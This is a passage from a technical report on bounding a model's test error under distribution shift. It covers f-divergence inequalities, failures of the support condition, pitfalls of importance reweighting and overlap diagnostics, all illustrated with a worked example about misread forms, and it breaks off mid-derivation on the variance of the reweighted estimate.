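Pinsker's inequality bounds total variation in terms of KL. It follows from the Hoeffding version of the KL bound when the loss is 1 on the outcomes that Q makes more likely and 0 elsewhere. The bound on KL in terms of chi-squared follows from Jensen's inequality. KL is the average of log w under Q, which is at most the log of the average of w under Q, and that average is 1 + χ².

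Agrawal and Horel describe Pinsker's inequality as the best possible quadratic relation between KL divergence and total variation. The best relation of any form is more complicated, and researchers found it only in 2003. More generally, finding the sharpest inequality between two f-divergences reduces to an optimisation over finitely many numbers, for much the same reason that two coins are enough for error rates.

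Converting a bound on one divergence into a bound on another usually gives a looser limit on the error rate. If KL is at most 0.191, the KL bound limits the error rate to 0.224, but converting to total variation first gives 0.356. Some conversions are also impossible. Suppose Q moves a probability of 0.001 onto an outcome with probability one in a billion under P. The total variation distance is only 0.001, but the chi-squared divergence is about 1,000 and the maximum ratio about a million. Both grow without limit as the outcome's probability under P approaches zero, so a bound on total variation can't bound either one.

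## The support condition behind each bound and what happens when it is broken

When an outcome has positive probability under Q but zero probability under P, absolute continuity fails and the likelihood ratio is infinite at that outcome. Some of the bounds above then become vacuous and others get looser, but reweighting still returns a plausible estimate that may be far too low.

In the forms example, suppose 5% of test forms are of a new kind that could not have occurred during calibration, such as a web form that the office launched afterwards. The other 95% follow the old test mix, so the shares under Q are 0.475 typed, 0.38 handwritten, 0.095 damaged and 0.05 new. The error rates on the three old kinds stay the same, so these forms contribute 0.95 · 0.090 = 0.0855 to the test error. The new forms can add anything from 0 to 0.05, so the test error lies between 0.0855 and 0.1355. More calibration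 data cannot narrow that range.

### The general definition of an f-divergence

The split Q = (1 − ε)Q₁ + εQ₀ from the first section is the Lebesgue decomposition of Q with respect to P. *A Direct Route to Markov Chain Convergence via Asymptotic Equivalence* (2026) calls the uncovered mass ε the "singular mass" and gives six equivalent descriptions of it. One is that ε is the total variation distance from Q to the nearest distribution that is absolutely continuous with respect to P. Any reweighting of the calibration data therefore stays at least ε away from Q, and in the example ε is 0.05.

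Let w = q/p wherever p is positive. Because w now describes only the covered part of Q, it averages to 1 − ε under P instead of 1. The general definition of an f-divergence is

D_f(Q‖P) = E_P[f(w)] + f'(∞) · ε, where f'(∞) = lim f(t)/t as t → ∞.

The second term is the limiting contribution of outcomes whose probability under P shrinks to zero. An outcome with probability p under P and q under Q contributes p · f(q/p), which equals q · f(t)/t at t = q/p. As p shrinks, t grows without limit and the contribution approaches q · f'(∞). *Smoothed f-Divergence Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2023) and *Moreau-Yosida f-divergences* (2021) both define f-divergences this way. *Fano's inequality for random variables* (2017) calls f'(∞) the "maximal slope", because the slope of a convex function never decreases and f'(∞) is its limit.

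The next table applies the definition to the forms. Reversed KL is KL(P‖Q), the KL divergence with the two distributions swapped. The error bounds are for the model with a calibration error of 4.7%, and each uses the actual divergence as its radius.

| Divergence | f(t) | f'(∞) | Old test mix | With 5% new forms | Error bound with new forms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL | t log t | ∞ | 0.191 | ∞ | vacuous |
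| Chi-squared | (t − 1)² | ∞ | 0.909 | ∞ | vacuous |
| Total variation | ½∣t − 1∣ | ½ | 0.200 | 0.225 | 0.272 |
| Squared Hellinger | ½(√t − 1)² | ½ | 0.036 | 0.061 | 0.290 |
| Reversed KL | −log t | 0 | 0.119 | 0.171 | 0.269 |

Each of the three finite bounds is about twice the highest possible test error, which is 0.1355. For total variation, the old forms contribute 0.200 to the divergence and the new ones contribute ½ · 0.05 = 0.025.

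New forms increase the reversed KL even though its slope is zero. They take probability away from the old kinds, which multiplies every ratio by 0.95 and adds −log 0.95 ≈ 0.051 to the divergence. How we write f can change the size of a finite slope, but not whether it is finite. Kuhn and colleagues list a slope of 1 for reversed KL because they use f(t) = −log t + t − 1. Adding t − 1 to f raises the slope by 1 and lowers E_P[f(w)] by ε, so the divergence stays the same.

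An f-divergence also includes a term for outcomes that disappear. *Hockey stick f-divergences* (2026) splits an f-divergence into three parts: an integral over the outcomes that both distributions can produce, the slope at infinity times the uncovered mass, and f(0) times the share of P that lies where Q has probability zero. For KL, f(0) is 0, but for reversed KL it is infinite. If the office stopped accepting typed forms, KL would stay finite but reversed KL would become infinite. New kinds of data alone do not make reversed KL infinite.

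### Which distributions lie within the radius

The set of distributions with D_f(Q‖P) ≤ ρ is called a ball of radius ρ around P. Among all distributions with uncovered mass ε, the closest to P is one that keeps P's proportions on the covered part, Q = (1 − ε)P + εQ₀. Its ratio is 1 − ε everywhere that P has mass, so its divergence is

f(1 − ε) + ε f'(∞).

If the slope is infinite, the divergence is infinite for every positive ε. A KL or chi-squared ball therefore contains no distribution with uncovered mass, however large its radius ρ is. Raising ρ from 1 to 1,000 admits more extreme reweightings of what P can already produce, but still no distribution that can produce web forms.

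If the slope is finite, the ball limits the uncovered mass but does not rule it out. The expression above equals ε for total variation, 1 − √(1 − ε) for squared Hellinger and −log(1 − ε) for reversed KL. With the radii from the table, the uncovered mass can reach 22.5%, 11.7% and 15.7% respectively.

When the slope is infinite, as it is for KL and chi-squared, a finite divergence implies Q ≪ P, but an infinite divergence does not prove that Q has mass where P has none. For the two normal distributions in the first section, Q ≪ P but the chi-squared divergence is infinite because the ratio grows too quickly in the tails. This example contradicts Kuhn and colleagues' statement that, when the slope is infinite, the divergence is finite if and only if Q ≪ P.

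The name "KL ball" is also ambiguous, because papers put the two distributions in different orders. *Smoothed f-Divergence Distributionally Robust Optimization* generates its KL divergence with −log t + t − 1, where t is the probability under the candidate distribution divided by the probability under the reference. This report calls that reversed KL, and a ball defined by it allows outcomes that have zero probability under the reference. The order is therefore worth checking before relying on a KL guarantee.

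Gao and Kleywegt (2016) object to both kinds of ball in *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance*. A KL ball can exclude distributions that matter in practice, while a reversed KL ball lets some probability move to any set, in an amount that depends only on the radius and not on how extreme the set is. Both problems arise because an f-divergence compares probabilities one outcome at a time and ignores how similar the outcomes are, so moving probability from a typed form to a nearly identical web form counts as much as moving it to a photograph of a cat.

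One example uses the grey levels of a photograph. The reference is a low-contrast copy, and the candidates are the true image and a version too dark to show much detail. The KL divergence from the copy is 5.05 for the true image and 2.33 for the dark one, so any KL ball large enough to include the true image also includes the dark one. The Wasserstein distance ranks them in the opposite order, at 30.7 for the true image and 84.0 for the dark one.

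### The largest loss in the dual

When the slope f'(∞) is finite, the dual formula for U(ρ) requires λ₀ + λ f'(∞) ≥ sup ℓ, where the supremum covers all possible outcomes. This condition is needed because an adversary choosing Q to maximise the dual's objective can add probability at an outcome z that P never produces. Each unit added there gains ℓ(z) − λ₀ and incurs a penalty of λ f'(∞). If the gain exceeds the penalty, the adversary can make the objective infinite by adding more and more probability, since the dual no longer requires probabilities to sum to one. A useful pair (λ, λ₀) must therefore make the penalty at least as large as the gain at every outcome, including outcomes that can't appear in the calibration data. When the slope is infinite, the penalty is infinite for any positive λ, so the condition holds automatically and the formula needs only an average under P.

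For total variation, the condition simplifies the dual to a single minimisation. Write L for the largest possible loss. The best λ₀ is the smallest one allowed, L − λ/2, and substituting it gives

U(ρ) = inf over λ between 0 and L of { λρ + E_P[max(ℓ, L − λ)] }.

Setting λ = L gives the earlier total variation bound, Lρ + μ. The calibration data determine μ but not L, which has to come from another source.

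This matters when new outcomes can be worse than anything seen in calibration. Suppose the loss is the time a clerk needs to correct a misread form, which is 10 minutes for any of the old kinds and 60 minutes for a web form, because the wrong entry goes straight into other systems. The calibration average is 0.47 minutes per form. If the model misreads every web form, the test average is 10 · 0.0855 + 60 · 0.05 ≈ 3.86 minutes. With L = 60, the total variation bound is 0.47 + 0.225 · 60 = 13.97 minutes, which is valid but very loose. With L = 10, the largest loss in the calibration data, the bound would be 2.72 minutes, which is too low if the model misreads every web form.

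If the slope is finite and nothing limits the loss on new outcomes, U(ρ) is infinite for every positive radius. The chi-squared bound needs no such limit only because no distribution in its ball includes new outcomes. If the office discarded the web forms as unreadable and computed chi-squared from the rest, it would get the old value of 0.909 and a bound of 2.49 minutes, which is also below 3.86.

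#### Restricted balls

Much of the robust-optimization literature imposes Q ≪ P as a separate requirement even when the slope is finite. Kuhn and colleagues call the result a restricted ball and trace it to a 2013 paper by Ben-Tal and four co-authors. The motive was computational, because when the reference distribution P is a list of n data points, Q ≪ P means that Q can only reweight those points, and finding the worst case is a convex problem in n weights. Alexander Shapiro later extended the dual to general reference distributions. Kuhn and colleagues note that most work on total variation balls uses the restricted version.

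The dual for a restricted ball is the same formula without the condition on sup ℓ. The largest loss that P can produce replaces the largest loss anywhere, so the bound can be lower. In the clerk example, the restricted bound of 2.72 minutes is correct for every Q in the restricted ball. The actual test distribution is outside that ball, even though its total variation distance from P is within the radius.

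The restriction often doesn't change a bound on the error rate. If the model makes some errors under P, the worst distribution in the two-coin argument adds no new outcomes, so both balls give the same bound. If it makes none, every reweighting of P also has zero error, so a restricted ball gives a bound of 0 at any radius, whereas the full total variation ball gives a bound of ρ. In the Colored MNIST experiment, the model made no errors under P, and the Hellinger certificate was correct only because its ball was not restricted.

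### Reweighting fails without warning

Reweighting estimates the test loss by averaging w · ℓ over the calibration examples. In the extended example, the true ratios are 0.68 for typed forms, 1.31 for handwritten ones and 9.5 for damaged ones. As the calibration sample grows, the average converges to 0.0855, the contribution of the old forms alone. Many implementations divide the weights by their sum, and the estimate then converges to 0.0855/0.95 = 0.090. If the model misreads every web form, the true error is 0.1355.

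The estimate implicitly sets the model's error rate on the new forms to zero without normalisation, and to the average error rate on the rest of the test data with it. Either value could be correct, but there is no evidence for either.

Nothing in the calculation looks unusual, because it evaluates w only at calibration examples, where the ratio is finite, and the forms with an infinite ratio are not in the sample. More calibration data also makes the estimate look more trustworthy, because it narrows the confidence interval. With 100,000 calibration forms, a 95% confidence interval for the unnormalised estimate would run from about 0.0815 to 0.0895. That interval accounts for sampling error but not for the error caused by the missing forms.

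The only sign of the web forms is that the true weights average 0.95 instead of 1 before normalisation. With 1,000 calibration forms, the average weight has a standard error of about 0.029, so a shortfall of 0.05 could easily be chance. About 3,000 forms would be needed for the shortfall to reach three standard errors. Normalising removes this sign by making the weights identical to those for the old test mix, so no statistic computed from the normalised weights can show whether the test mix includes web forms.

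*Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* calls importance weighting "inapplicable" when the calibration distribution does not cover the test distribution. This is right in theory, but a practitioner who uses importance weighting anyway gets no error message. An infinite KL or chi-squared divergence is safer in this respect, because anyone who computes it correctly, with the new forms included, learns that the bound is vacuous.

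The danger is greater when someone leaves the new forms out of the divergence calculation. Suppose a model has an error rate of 0.1% on every old kind of form. In the previous section, the two lowest bounds for a calibration error of 0.1% were 0.010 from the maximum ratio and 0.031 from chi-squared. If this model misreads every web form, its test error is about 0.051, which exceeds both bounds. The total variation bound of 0.201 is much looser but still holds.

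### The level at which the condition must hold

So far we have compared the distributions of whole outcomes (x, y). But the average loss depends only on the distribution of the loss, and coverage depends only on the distribution of the score. We can therefore apply the bounds directly to those distributions, which requires a weaker support condition.

The reason is the data-processing inequality: passing two distributions through the same rule cannot increase the divergence between them. *Lower bounds for hypothesis testing based on information theory* states it for any Markov kernel, which is a rule that may involve randomness, such as the coin tosses used earlier for losses between 0 and M. Let T be a function of the outcome, such as its loss, and let P_T and Q_T be the distributions of T under P and Q. Then

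D_f(Q_T‖P_T) ≤ D_f(Q‖P).

When Q ≪ P, this is Jensen's inequality again. The likelihood ratio of T at a value t is the average of w over the outcomes with T = t, and averaging before applying a convex function cannot give a larger result than averaging afterwards. If Q also has uncovered mass, some new outcomes may share a value of T with old ones. They raise the ratio at that value by some amount h, which raises f by at most h · f'(∞), because the slope of f never exceeds f'(∞). The original divergence already counts these outcomes at f'(∞) per unit of mass, so the total cannot rise. Any mass that remains uncovered after the mapping contributes the same amount as before.

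Absolute continuity of the outcomes therefore implies absolute continuity of the losses, but the losses can satisfy the condition even when the outcomes do not. In the extended example, web forms have probability zero under P, but the model still gives some wrong answers under P. If it misreads every web form, the loss is 1 with probability 0.047 under P and 0.1355 under Q. The KL divergence between these two loss distributions is 0.059 and the chi-squared divergence is 0.175, although both are infinite between the distributions of forms. A model could even move to a completely different set of documents and still have a loss distribution close to the one in calibration.

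This explains why the KL bound of 0.224 for the old test mix happens to remain above 0.1355. A KL bound with radius 0.191 holds whenever the divergence between the loss distributions is at most 0.191, and here it is 0.059. The office cannot determine this from the forms alone, because the loss compares the model's answer with the true label. If it had enough labelled test data, it could estimate the test error directly and would not need the bound. Otherwise, it must assume both absolute continuity of the losses and a radius for their divergence.

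For the same reason, switching from inputs to losses does not make reweighting work. The ratio between the two loss distributions at ℓ = 1 is 0.1355/0.047 ≈ 2.9, but knowing this ratio would mean already knowing the test error. A ratio estimated from unlabelled data has to be a ratio of input distributions, where the support gap remains.

#### Representations that hide the gap

An alternative is to compare a function of the inputs, which needs no labels. A common choice is a neural network's internal representation φ(x), which can make two distributions overlap when the original inputs do not. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* examines a popular family of training methods based on this idea. These methods train a representation and a predictor together to minimise the error on the labelled data plus a penalty for any difference between the distributions of φ(x)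 in the two datasets. The motivation is that high-dimensional inputs contain many details that distinguish the datasets but don't matter for the label, so discarding them should bring the datasets together.

The paper gives a small example of how this can go wrong. The inputs are points in a square centred on the origin, and the label is 1 if the point lies in the upper half. Labelled points come only from the upper-left and lower-right quadrants, and test points come only from the other two, so the uncovered mass of the inputs is 1. If the representation keeps only one coordinate, whichever it is, that coordinate has the same distribution in both datasets, so the uncovered mass of the representation is 0.

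If the representation keeps the vertical coordinate, the predictor can be right on every point in both datasets. If it keeps the horizontal coordinate, the predictor can still be right on every labelled point, because the left points there are also the upper points. In the test quadrants the left points are the lower ones, so this predictor is wrong every time. Both solutions have zero training error and zero penalty, so the labelled data and unlabelled test inputs are not enough to distinguish a test error rate of 0% from one of 100%.

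People often justify these methods by citing a standard theorem of Shai Ben-David and co-authors, which does not require overlapping supports. It bounds the test error by the sum of three terms: the error on the labelled data, a distance between the two input distributions, and the smallest total error that any single predictor in the class can achieve on both datasets. In the example, the first two terms are zero for either coordinate. For the horizontal coordinate, the third term is 1, because any predictor that is right about a position in one dataset is wrong about it in the other. The theorem is therefore correct, but the term that matters depends on test labels. The paper proves that restricting predictors to a representation can never reduce this term and may increase it, even while the distance between the input distributions falls.

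The covariate shift assumption can hold for the full input x but fail for its representation φ(x), because inputs that share a representation may occur in different proportions in each dataset.

The same thing can happen with forms if the office's representation ignores layout, because it may then map web forms to the same values as typed forms. The merged category has a share of 0.70 under P and 0.525 under Q, so its ratio is 0.75. The weights now average exactly 1 and the KL divergence between the representations is a finite 0.166, so both warning signs disappear. The reweighted error is 0.0865, because the calculation assigns web forms the 2% error rate of typed forms. The data-processing inequality guarantees only that the divergence between representations is no larger than the divergence between outcomes. Bounding the loss requires an upper limit on the divergence between losses, which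 comparing φ(x) alone does not provide.

### Why a ball around the sample does not contain the test distribution

The previous section ruled out centring a Hellinger ball on the calibration sample when the data are continuous, and the same problem affects every divergence in the table. Let P̂ be the empirical distribution, which gives each of the n calibration examples probability 1/n. If Q is continuous, as it would be for exact measurements of temperature or sound level, its uncovered mass relative to P̂ is 1, however large n is, and all of P̂ lies where Q has probability zero. The divergence is then f(0) + f'(∞), its largest possible value, which is 1 for total variation and squared Hellinger and infinite for the other three. A ball around P̂ with any smaller radius excludes every continuous distribution, including the P that produced the sample.

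Practitioners still use balls around P̂ to account for sampling error in the calibration loss. Kuhn and colleagues report a result of Henry Lam on reversed KL balls whose radius shrinks in proportion to 1/n. The worst average loss in such a ball is an upper confidence bound on the average loss under P, and for large samples it is the least conservative bound of its kind at a fixed confidence level. The bound works even though P is not in the ball, because its justification concerns how the worst-case average varies from sample to sample. A radius chosen this way accounts only for sampling error, so it provides no protection against a shift to Q.

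To bound the loss under a shift, we have to centre the ball on P and use the sample only to estimate the quantities in the bound, as the Hellinger certificate does. The problem is milder for error rates because the loss has only two values. Once the sample contains at least one error and one correct answer, the empirical loss distribution covers every possible loss distribution, leaving only ordinary sampling error.

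Another approach is to group the outcomes into finitely many bins, as we did by sorting forms into kinds. Gao and Kleywegt describe this as typical when using f-divergences. A ball around the observed shares can then contain the true shares. But if the calibration sample contains no damaged forms, that bin is empty, and the estimated KL and chi-squared divergences are infinite even under the old test mix, where Q ≪ P holds. The damaged forms then can't be distinguished from the web forms, since both are present in the test data and absent from the calibration sample.

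## Checking whether test data lie inside the calibration support

If a kind of data is missing from the calibration sample, we can put an upper bound on its probability under P, but we can't tell from the sample whether it is rare or impossible.

### What an empty region shows

If a region A of the input space is chosen before looking at the calibration data and has probability P(A), then n independent calibration points all miss it with probability (1 − P(A))ⁿ. This is below 5% when P(A) exceeds 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is about 3/n. So if no calibration point falls in A, we can conclude with 95% confidence that P(A) is below about 3/n. Mandap, Hipolito and colleagues (2026), in *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening*, use the exact limit to plan audits of software that flags AI-written text. To show a false-alarm rate below 0.1%, an auditor needs 2,995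 human-written documents with no false alarms.

With 10,000 calibration points, the upper limit on P(A) is 0.0003. If 5% of test data fall in A, the average likelihood ratio there is at least 0.05/0.0003 ≈ 167. This average has no upper limit, because much smaller values of P(A) are just as consistent with finding no calibration points in A. The next table gives the smallest possible divergence for three such values.

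| P(A) | Average ratio in A | Chi-squared | KL | Total variation | Squared Hellinger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 in 10,000 | 167 | 8.2 | 0.21 | 0.050 | 0.022 |
| 1 in a billion | 50 million | 2.5 million | 0.84 | 0.050 | 0.025 |
| 0 | ∞ | ∞ | ∞ | 0.050 | 0.025 |

Total variation and Hellinger distance hardly depend on whether A is rare or impossible, whereas chi-squared depends on little else.

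The 3/n rule fails if we choose the region by looking for gaps in the calibration data. For continuous inputs, the set of all inputs except the n calibration points contains no calibration data but has probability one. Choosing the region from the test data keeps the rule valid, because the test data are independent of the calibration data. If we examine k regions, the 3 becomes log(20k), or about 7.6 for 100 regions. The calibration points must also be independent of each other. If 10,000 forms came from only 50 clients, the relevant n may be closer to 50.

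### Why no sample can establish absolute continuity for continuous inputs

Suppose a procedure uses the two samples to decide whether to certify that Q ≪ P, and it certifies this falsely at most 5% of the time, whatever P and Q are. If the inputs are continuous, the procedure also certifies at most 5% of the time when P and Q are identical, so it does no better than ignoring the data and certifying at random 5% of the time.

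Hore and Barber (2026), in *Distribution-free certificate of similarity between distributions with blurred total variation distance*, prove the corresponding result for total variation. If P and Q share no single point of positive probability, any 95% upper confidence limit that is valid for all distributions must equal 1, the largest possible distance, at least 95% of the time. Their proof carries over to absolute continuity:

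1. Draw a very long list of N points from P, and let P_N be the distribution that picks one of them at random.
2. A continuous Q gives the whole list probability zero, so its uncovered mass relative to P_N is 1. The procedure may therefore certify at most 5% of the time when the calibration data come from P_N.
3. Averaged over possible lists, n draws from P_N are indistinguishable from n draws from P unless the same point comes up twice. The probability of a repeat is at most n(n − 1)/(2N), which is 0.00005 for n = 10,000 and N = 10¹².
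4. The procedure can therefore certify at most 5.005% of the time when the data come from P. Since N can be as large as we like, the limit is 5%.

Samples can't refute absolute continuity (Q ≪ P). If we replace P with a mixture that draws from Q once in a billion times, Q ≪ P holds, but 10,000 calibration points have only about a 1 in 100,000 chance of including a draw from Q. Data can show that P and Q differ and that the likelihood ratio is large somewhere, but not that it is infinite.

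Large finite domains are nearly as hard. According to *Testing Distributions Against Bounded Distinguishers* (2026), testing whether a distribution over n yes/no features is uniform takes on the order of 2^(n/2) samples, or about 10¹⁵ for 100 features.

Stronger conclusions require assumptions or a coarser comparison. *Sample Complexity of Nonparametric Closeness Testing for Continuous Distributions* (2025) assumes smooth densities and describes sorting the data into finitely many bins as a common alternative. Hore and Barber add the same random noise to the inputs from both distributions and measure the total variation between the results. This "blurred" distance has useful upper confidence limits without assumptions. It can't exceed the original distance, but it can be small when the original is large. Normally distributed noise gives every region of positive volume positive probability,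 so the blurred distributions automatically satisfy the support condition. Under covariate shift, a small blurred distance still limits the rise in average loss if the model's error rate varies little between inputs that the noise could make hard to tell apart.

### Counting known categories

Since no check can settle the question, a practitioner has to combine several with different weaknesses. The simplest is counting, in which the office lists each form's recorded attributes, such as type, language and scanner, and looks for values that occur in the test data but not in the calibration data. This finds the web forms immediately. It also finds the jammed sensor from the first section, because the reading 0.5 keeps recurring in the test data.

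Counting cannot detect changes in anything that nobody recorded, such as a new layout for typed forms. It also works poorly for combinations of attributes. Ten attributes with four values each have about a million combinations, so 10,000 calibration forms leave at least 99% of them empty.

### A classifier that separates calibration from test inputs

For images or text, we can train a classifier to distinguish the two datasets. Label the n calibration inputs 0 and the m test inputs 1, and let π(x) be the predicted probability that input x is a test input. By Bayes' rule, if π is correct,

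w(x) = (n/m) · π(x)/(1 − π(x)).

With 10,000 calibration forms and 1,000 test forms from the old test mix, each dataset contains about 100 damaged forms. The correct score for a damaged form is therefore 0.5, and the ratio is 10 · 0.5/0.5 = 10. A later section covers how to fit π well.

The classifier's overall accuracy is a poor sign of uncovered mass. With equally large datasets, the best possible accuracy is (1 + TV)/2. In the forms example, this rises only from 60.0% for the old test mix to 61.3% when 5% of forms are web forms. The highest scores are more relevant but less reliable. Logistic regression never gives a score of exactly 1, so its estimated ratios are finite even where the true ratio is infinite. A classifier that has memorised its training data can give every test input in that data a score near 1, even if P = Q.

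Lei, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Distribution-Free Assessment of Population Overlap in Observational Studies*, show that the most extreme estimated score can badly misstate the overlap, even with a large sample and a correctly specified model. They propose a more reliable test that trains the classifier on one half of the data and applies it to the other. In one version, we calculate the share of test inputs that score above a threshold and divide it by the same share for calibration inputs. The true value of this ratio can't exceed the maximum ratio w_max, so a lower confidence limit on it is also a lower confidence limit on w_max. The limit is valid even if the classifier is poor, because the classifier is fixed before we look at the second half.

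Lei and colleagues convert such limits into an "O-value", an upper confidence limit on the largest number O for which all the true scores lie between O and 1 − O. A small O-value is strong evidence of poor overlap, but a large one is not evidence of good overlap. An ordinary test of whether P = Q is too strict. With equally large datasets, true scores between 0.4 and 0.6 correspond to ratios between 0.67 and 1.5, which cause little trouble, yet the test would reject equality if the sample were large enough.

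*Testing Limited Overlap* (Ma, Sasaki and Wang, 2024) proposes a test that uses only a few extreme scores. Rejecting its null hypothesis indicates that overlap problems are absent or very mild. No assumption-free test can support that conclusion, so this one relies on assumptions about how scores behave near the extremes.

A moderate score doesn't guarantee that there are calibration data nearby, because a classifier also gives scores in regions where it saw almost no data. *Characterization of Overlap in Observational Studies* (2019) therefore requires a point to have a moderate score and to lie in a small region that contains most of the data. Mishra and Liu (2025), in *ODD*, likewise define overlap by a minimum density under both distributions, because any two normal distributions would overlap completely if positive density were enough. In practice they replace the densities with a classifier's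 scores and use these to tighten an estimated bound on test error. This step assumes that the classifier is accurate.

### The average ratio and the effective sample size

As in the previous section, the correct ratio averages 1 − ε over P, so an average clearly below 1 suggests uncovered mass. We should compute this average on calibration inputs that were not used to fit the ratio. Some fitting methods force the average to equal 1, which removes the signal just as normalising does. Data that are rare under P but more common under Q can produce the same shortfall without any uncovered mass. Suppose a kind of form has probability 1 in 100,000 under P and 5% under Q. A sample of 10,000 calibration forms has a 90% chance of containing none, and the average ratio would then be about 0.95.

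The effective sample size measures how unequal the weights are:

n_eff = (Σw)²/Σw².

The effective sample size equals n when all the weights are equal, and when Q ≪ P it is close to n/(1 + χ²) for large samples. A low value shows that a few calibration points dominate the reweighted estimate. Normalising the weights does not change the effective sample size, so it cannot be used to detect test mass outside the calibration support.

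| Quantity in the forms example | Old test mix | With 5% web forms |
|---|---|---|
| Test forms of a kind impossible under P | 0% | 5% |
| Best classifier accuracy | 60.0% | 61.3% |
| Average ratio under P | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| Effective size of 1,000 calibration forms | 524 | 524 |

The effective sample size can even be highest when the sample represents Q least well. Suppose a kind of form has probability 1 in 10,000 under P and 5% under Q, and all other forms keep their relative proportions. If a sample of 10,000 contains one such form, its weight of 500 reduces the effective sample size to about 390. If the sample contains none, which happens 37% of the time, the effective sample size is 10,000.

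### Distance to the nearest calibration points

The last check measures the distance from each test input to its nearest calibration inputs and compares it with the same distance for held-out calibration inputs. If we flag test inputs whose distance exceeds the 99th percentile of the held-out distances, we should flag about 1% of them when P = Q. A much higher share suggests that some test data lie where calibration data are sparse or absent. This check can find isolated test inputs that are too few for a classifier to learn from.

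A nearest-neighbor distance check misses new inputs that lie close to calibration inputs. The jammed reading of exactly 0.5 has positive probability in the test distribution and zero probability in the uniform calibration distribution, but among 10,000 uniform readings the nearest is typically within 0.0001 of it. The result also depends on the distance measure, and in high dimensions most distances become similar. With 1,000 independent normal features of variance 1, the squared distance between two random points is about 2,000, with a standard deviation of 89. Moving one feature by five standard deviations adds only 25 on average, which is too little to stand out.

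### Overlap in high dimension

Small differences in many features can combine into very large likelihood ratios. Suppose a form has 1,000 independent boxes, each ticked with probability 50% under P and 55% under Q. The likelihood ratio of Q to P for each box is 1.1 if it is ticked and 0.9 if not. These ratios multiply across the form, so the largest possible ratio is 1.1¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10⁴¹, and the chi-squared divergence is about 21,000. Absolute continuity holds because every pattern of ticks is possible under both distributions, but a classifier that only counts the ticks can still separate the two datasets with about 94% accuracy.

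*Overlap in observational studies with high-dimensional covariates* (D'Amour, Ding and colleagues, 2017) shows how restrictive it is to assume a bounded ratio when there are many features. In causal inference, researchers compare people who received a treatment with people who did not. Recording more about each person makes it more plausible that the comparison accounts for all relevant differences, but it also makes the two groups easier to tell apart. The covariate shift assumption involves the same trade-off.

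Their argument starts from a ratio that always lies between w_min and w_max. The product (w_max − w)(w − w_min) is then never negative, and averaging it over P gives

χ² ≤ (w_max − 1)(1 − w_min).

Next, they apply the Cauchy–Schwarz bound from the second section to a weighted sum of the features instead of the loss. Choosing the weights in the direction of the difference in means shows that, across p features, the average absolute difference between the means under P and Q is at most

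√(λχ²/p),

where λ is the largest eigenvalue of the features' covariance matrix under P. For independent features with variance 1, λ = 1. A maximum ratio of 10 then limits the average difference to 3/√p standard deviations, which is 0.3 for 100 features and 0.03 for 10,000. The boxes differ by 0.1 standard deviations each, so with 1,000 of them a maximum ratio of 10 is already impossible.

The restriction is weaker when features are strongly correlated. If a few underlying factors account for most of the variation, λ grows in proportion to p and the limit does not shrink. Overlap is also easier to achieve if the ratio depends on only a few features. For example, if only the frequencies of form types change, a bounded ratio between the new and old frequencies is enough, however detailed the images are.

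One response to poor overlap is to discard inputs with extreme scores, but D'Amour and colleagues show that this can remove much of the data. If we keep only inputs with true scores between η and 1 − η, we can keep at most a fraction (1 − accuracy)/η of them, where accuracy is that of the best classifier. With η = 0.1, we could keep at most 57% of the data in the tick-box example, and at most 10% if the classifier were 99% accurate. Discarding inputs also changes the population the result applies to.

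### Comparing performance where both populations have data

When some labelled test data are available, we can ask how much of a drop in performance occurs on inputs that both populations share. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, define a shared distribution S over inputs, with density

s(x) ∝ p(x)q(x)/(p(x) + q(x)).

The density of S is high where both p and q are high and zero where either is zero. To average over S, we weight calibration examples by q/(p + q) and test examples by p/(p + q), then divide by the sum of the weights. If the two datasets are the same size, these weights are the classifier's scores π and 1 − π. Before normalisation they never exceed 1, whereas reweighting directly to Q can produce very large weights.

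Write R_P(x) and R_Q(x) for the average loss at input x under each distribution. The rise in loss from P to Q is then the sum of three terms:

- E_S[R_P] − E_P[R_P], the effect of moving from calibration inputs to shared inputs
- E_S[R_Q − R_P], the effect of changes in the labels given the inputs
- E_Q[R_Q] − E_S[R_Q], the effect of moving from shared inputs to test inputs.

In the forms example with 5% web forms, S consists of 62% typed, 36% handwritten and 2% damaged forms, with an error rate of 5.6%. If the model misreads every web form, the error rises by 8.9 percentage points, from 4.7% to 13.6%. Moving to shared inputs accounts for 0.9 points, label changes for none and moving to test inputs for 7.9 (the parts do not add up exactly because of rounding). The last term includes both damaged forms, which are rare in calibration, and web forms, which cannot occur there, so a large value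 does not prove that there is uncovered mass. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that the split between the two input terms is partly arbitrary.

Their case study on US census data shows how the terms can help choose a remedy. The model predicts whether a person has a job. When the training data included only people aged 25 or under, accuracy on the general population was 66%, and most of the drop came from the move from shared to target inputs. Training a new model on additional data from all ages raised accuracy to 73%. In another version, the training data included all ages but overrepresented young people, and accuracy was 69%. The move from training to shared inputs accounted for more of the drop, which suggested that reweighting the existing data would help. Doing so raised accuracy to 80% without any new data.

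### Which bounds remain available

Firm evidence that some test data lie outside the calibration support usually comes from knowing how the data arose, for example that the office launched the web form after calibration. A bound for this case needs either a limit on the loss for the new inputs or an assumption that connects them to the old ones. Chen and Xia (2025), in *General and Estimable Learning Bound Unifying Covariate and Concept Shifts*, assume that the model's output and the loss change only gradually. Their bound depends on how far calibration inputs must move to reach the positions of test inputs, so it remains well defined when the supports differ. It also includes a term for how much labels differ between matched inputs.

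| Result of the checks | What we still have to assume | Bounds available |
|---|---|---|
| No sign of uncovered mass | Q ≪ P, which the data cannot confirm | Reweighting, and all the divergence bounds if a radius is justified |
| Very large ratios | That the extreme ratios are finite, or a limit on the loss where they occur | Total variation or Hellinger bounds; reweighting with clipped weights and an allowance for the clipped part. Maximum-ratio and chi-squared bounds are often vacuous |
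| Clear uncovered mass | A maximum loss on new inputs, or gradual change between old and new inputs | Total variation or Hellinger bounds; a bound on the covered part plus the worst case elsewhere, perhaps with abstention; transport-based bounds |

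## Reweighting calibration data when the likelihood ratio is known

If Q ≪ P and we know the likelihood ratio w at every calibration example, we can estimate the test loss directly instead of bounding it over all shifts of a given size. The remaining uncertainty comes from the calibration sample, and large ratios increase it.

### The reweighted average loss and its variance

With n calibration examples, the importance-weighted estimate of the test loss is

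R̂ = (1/n) Σ wᵢℓᵢ.

By the change-of-measure identity, its expected value is the test loss R = E_Q[ℓ]. Its variance is

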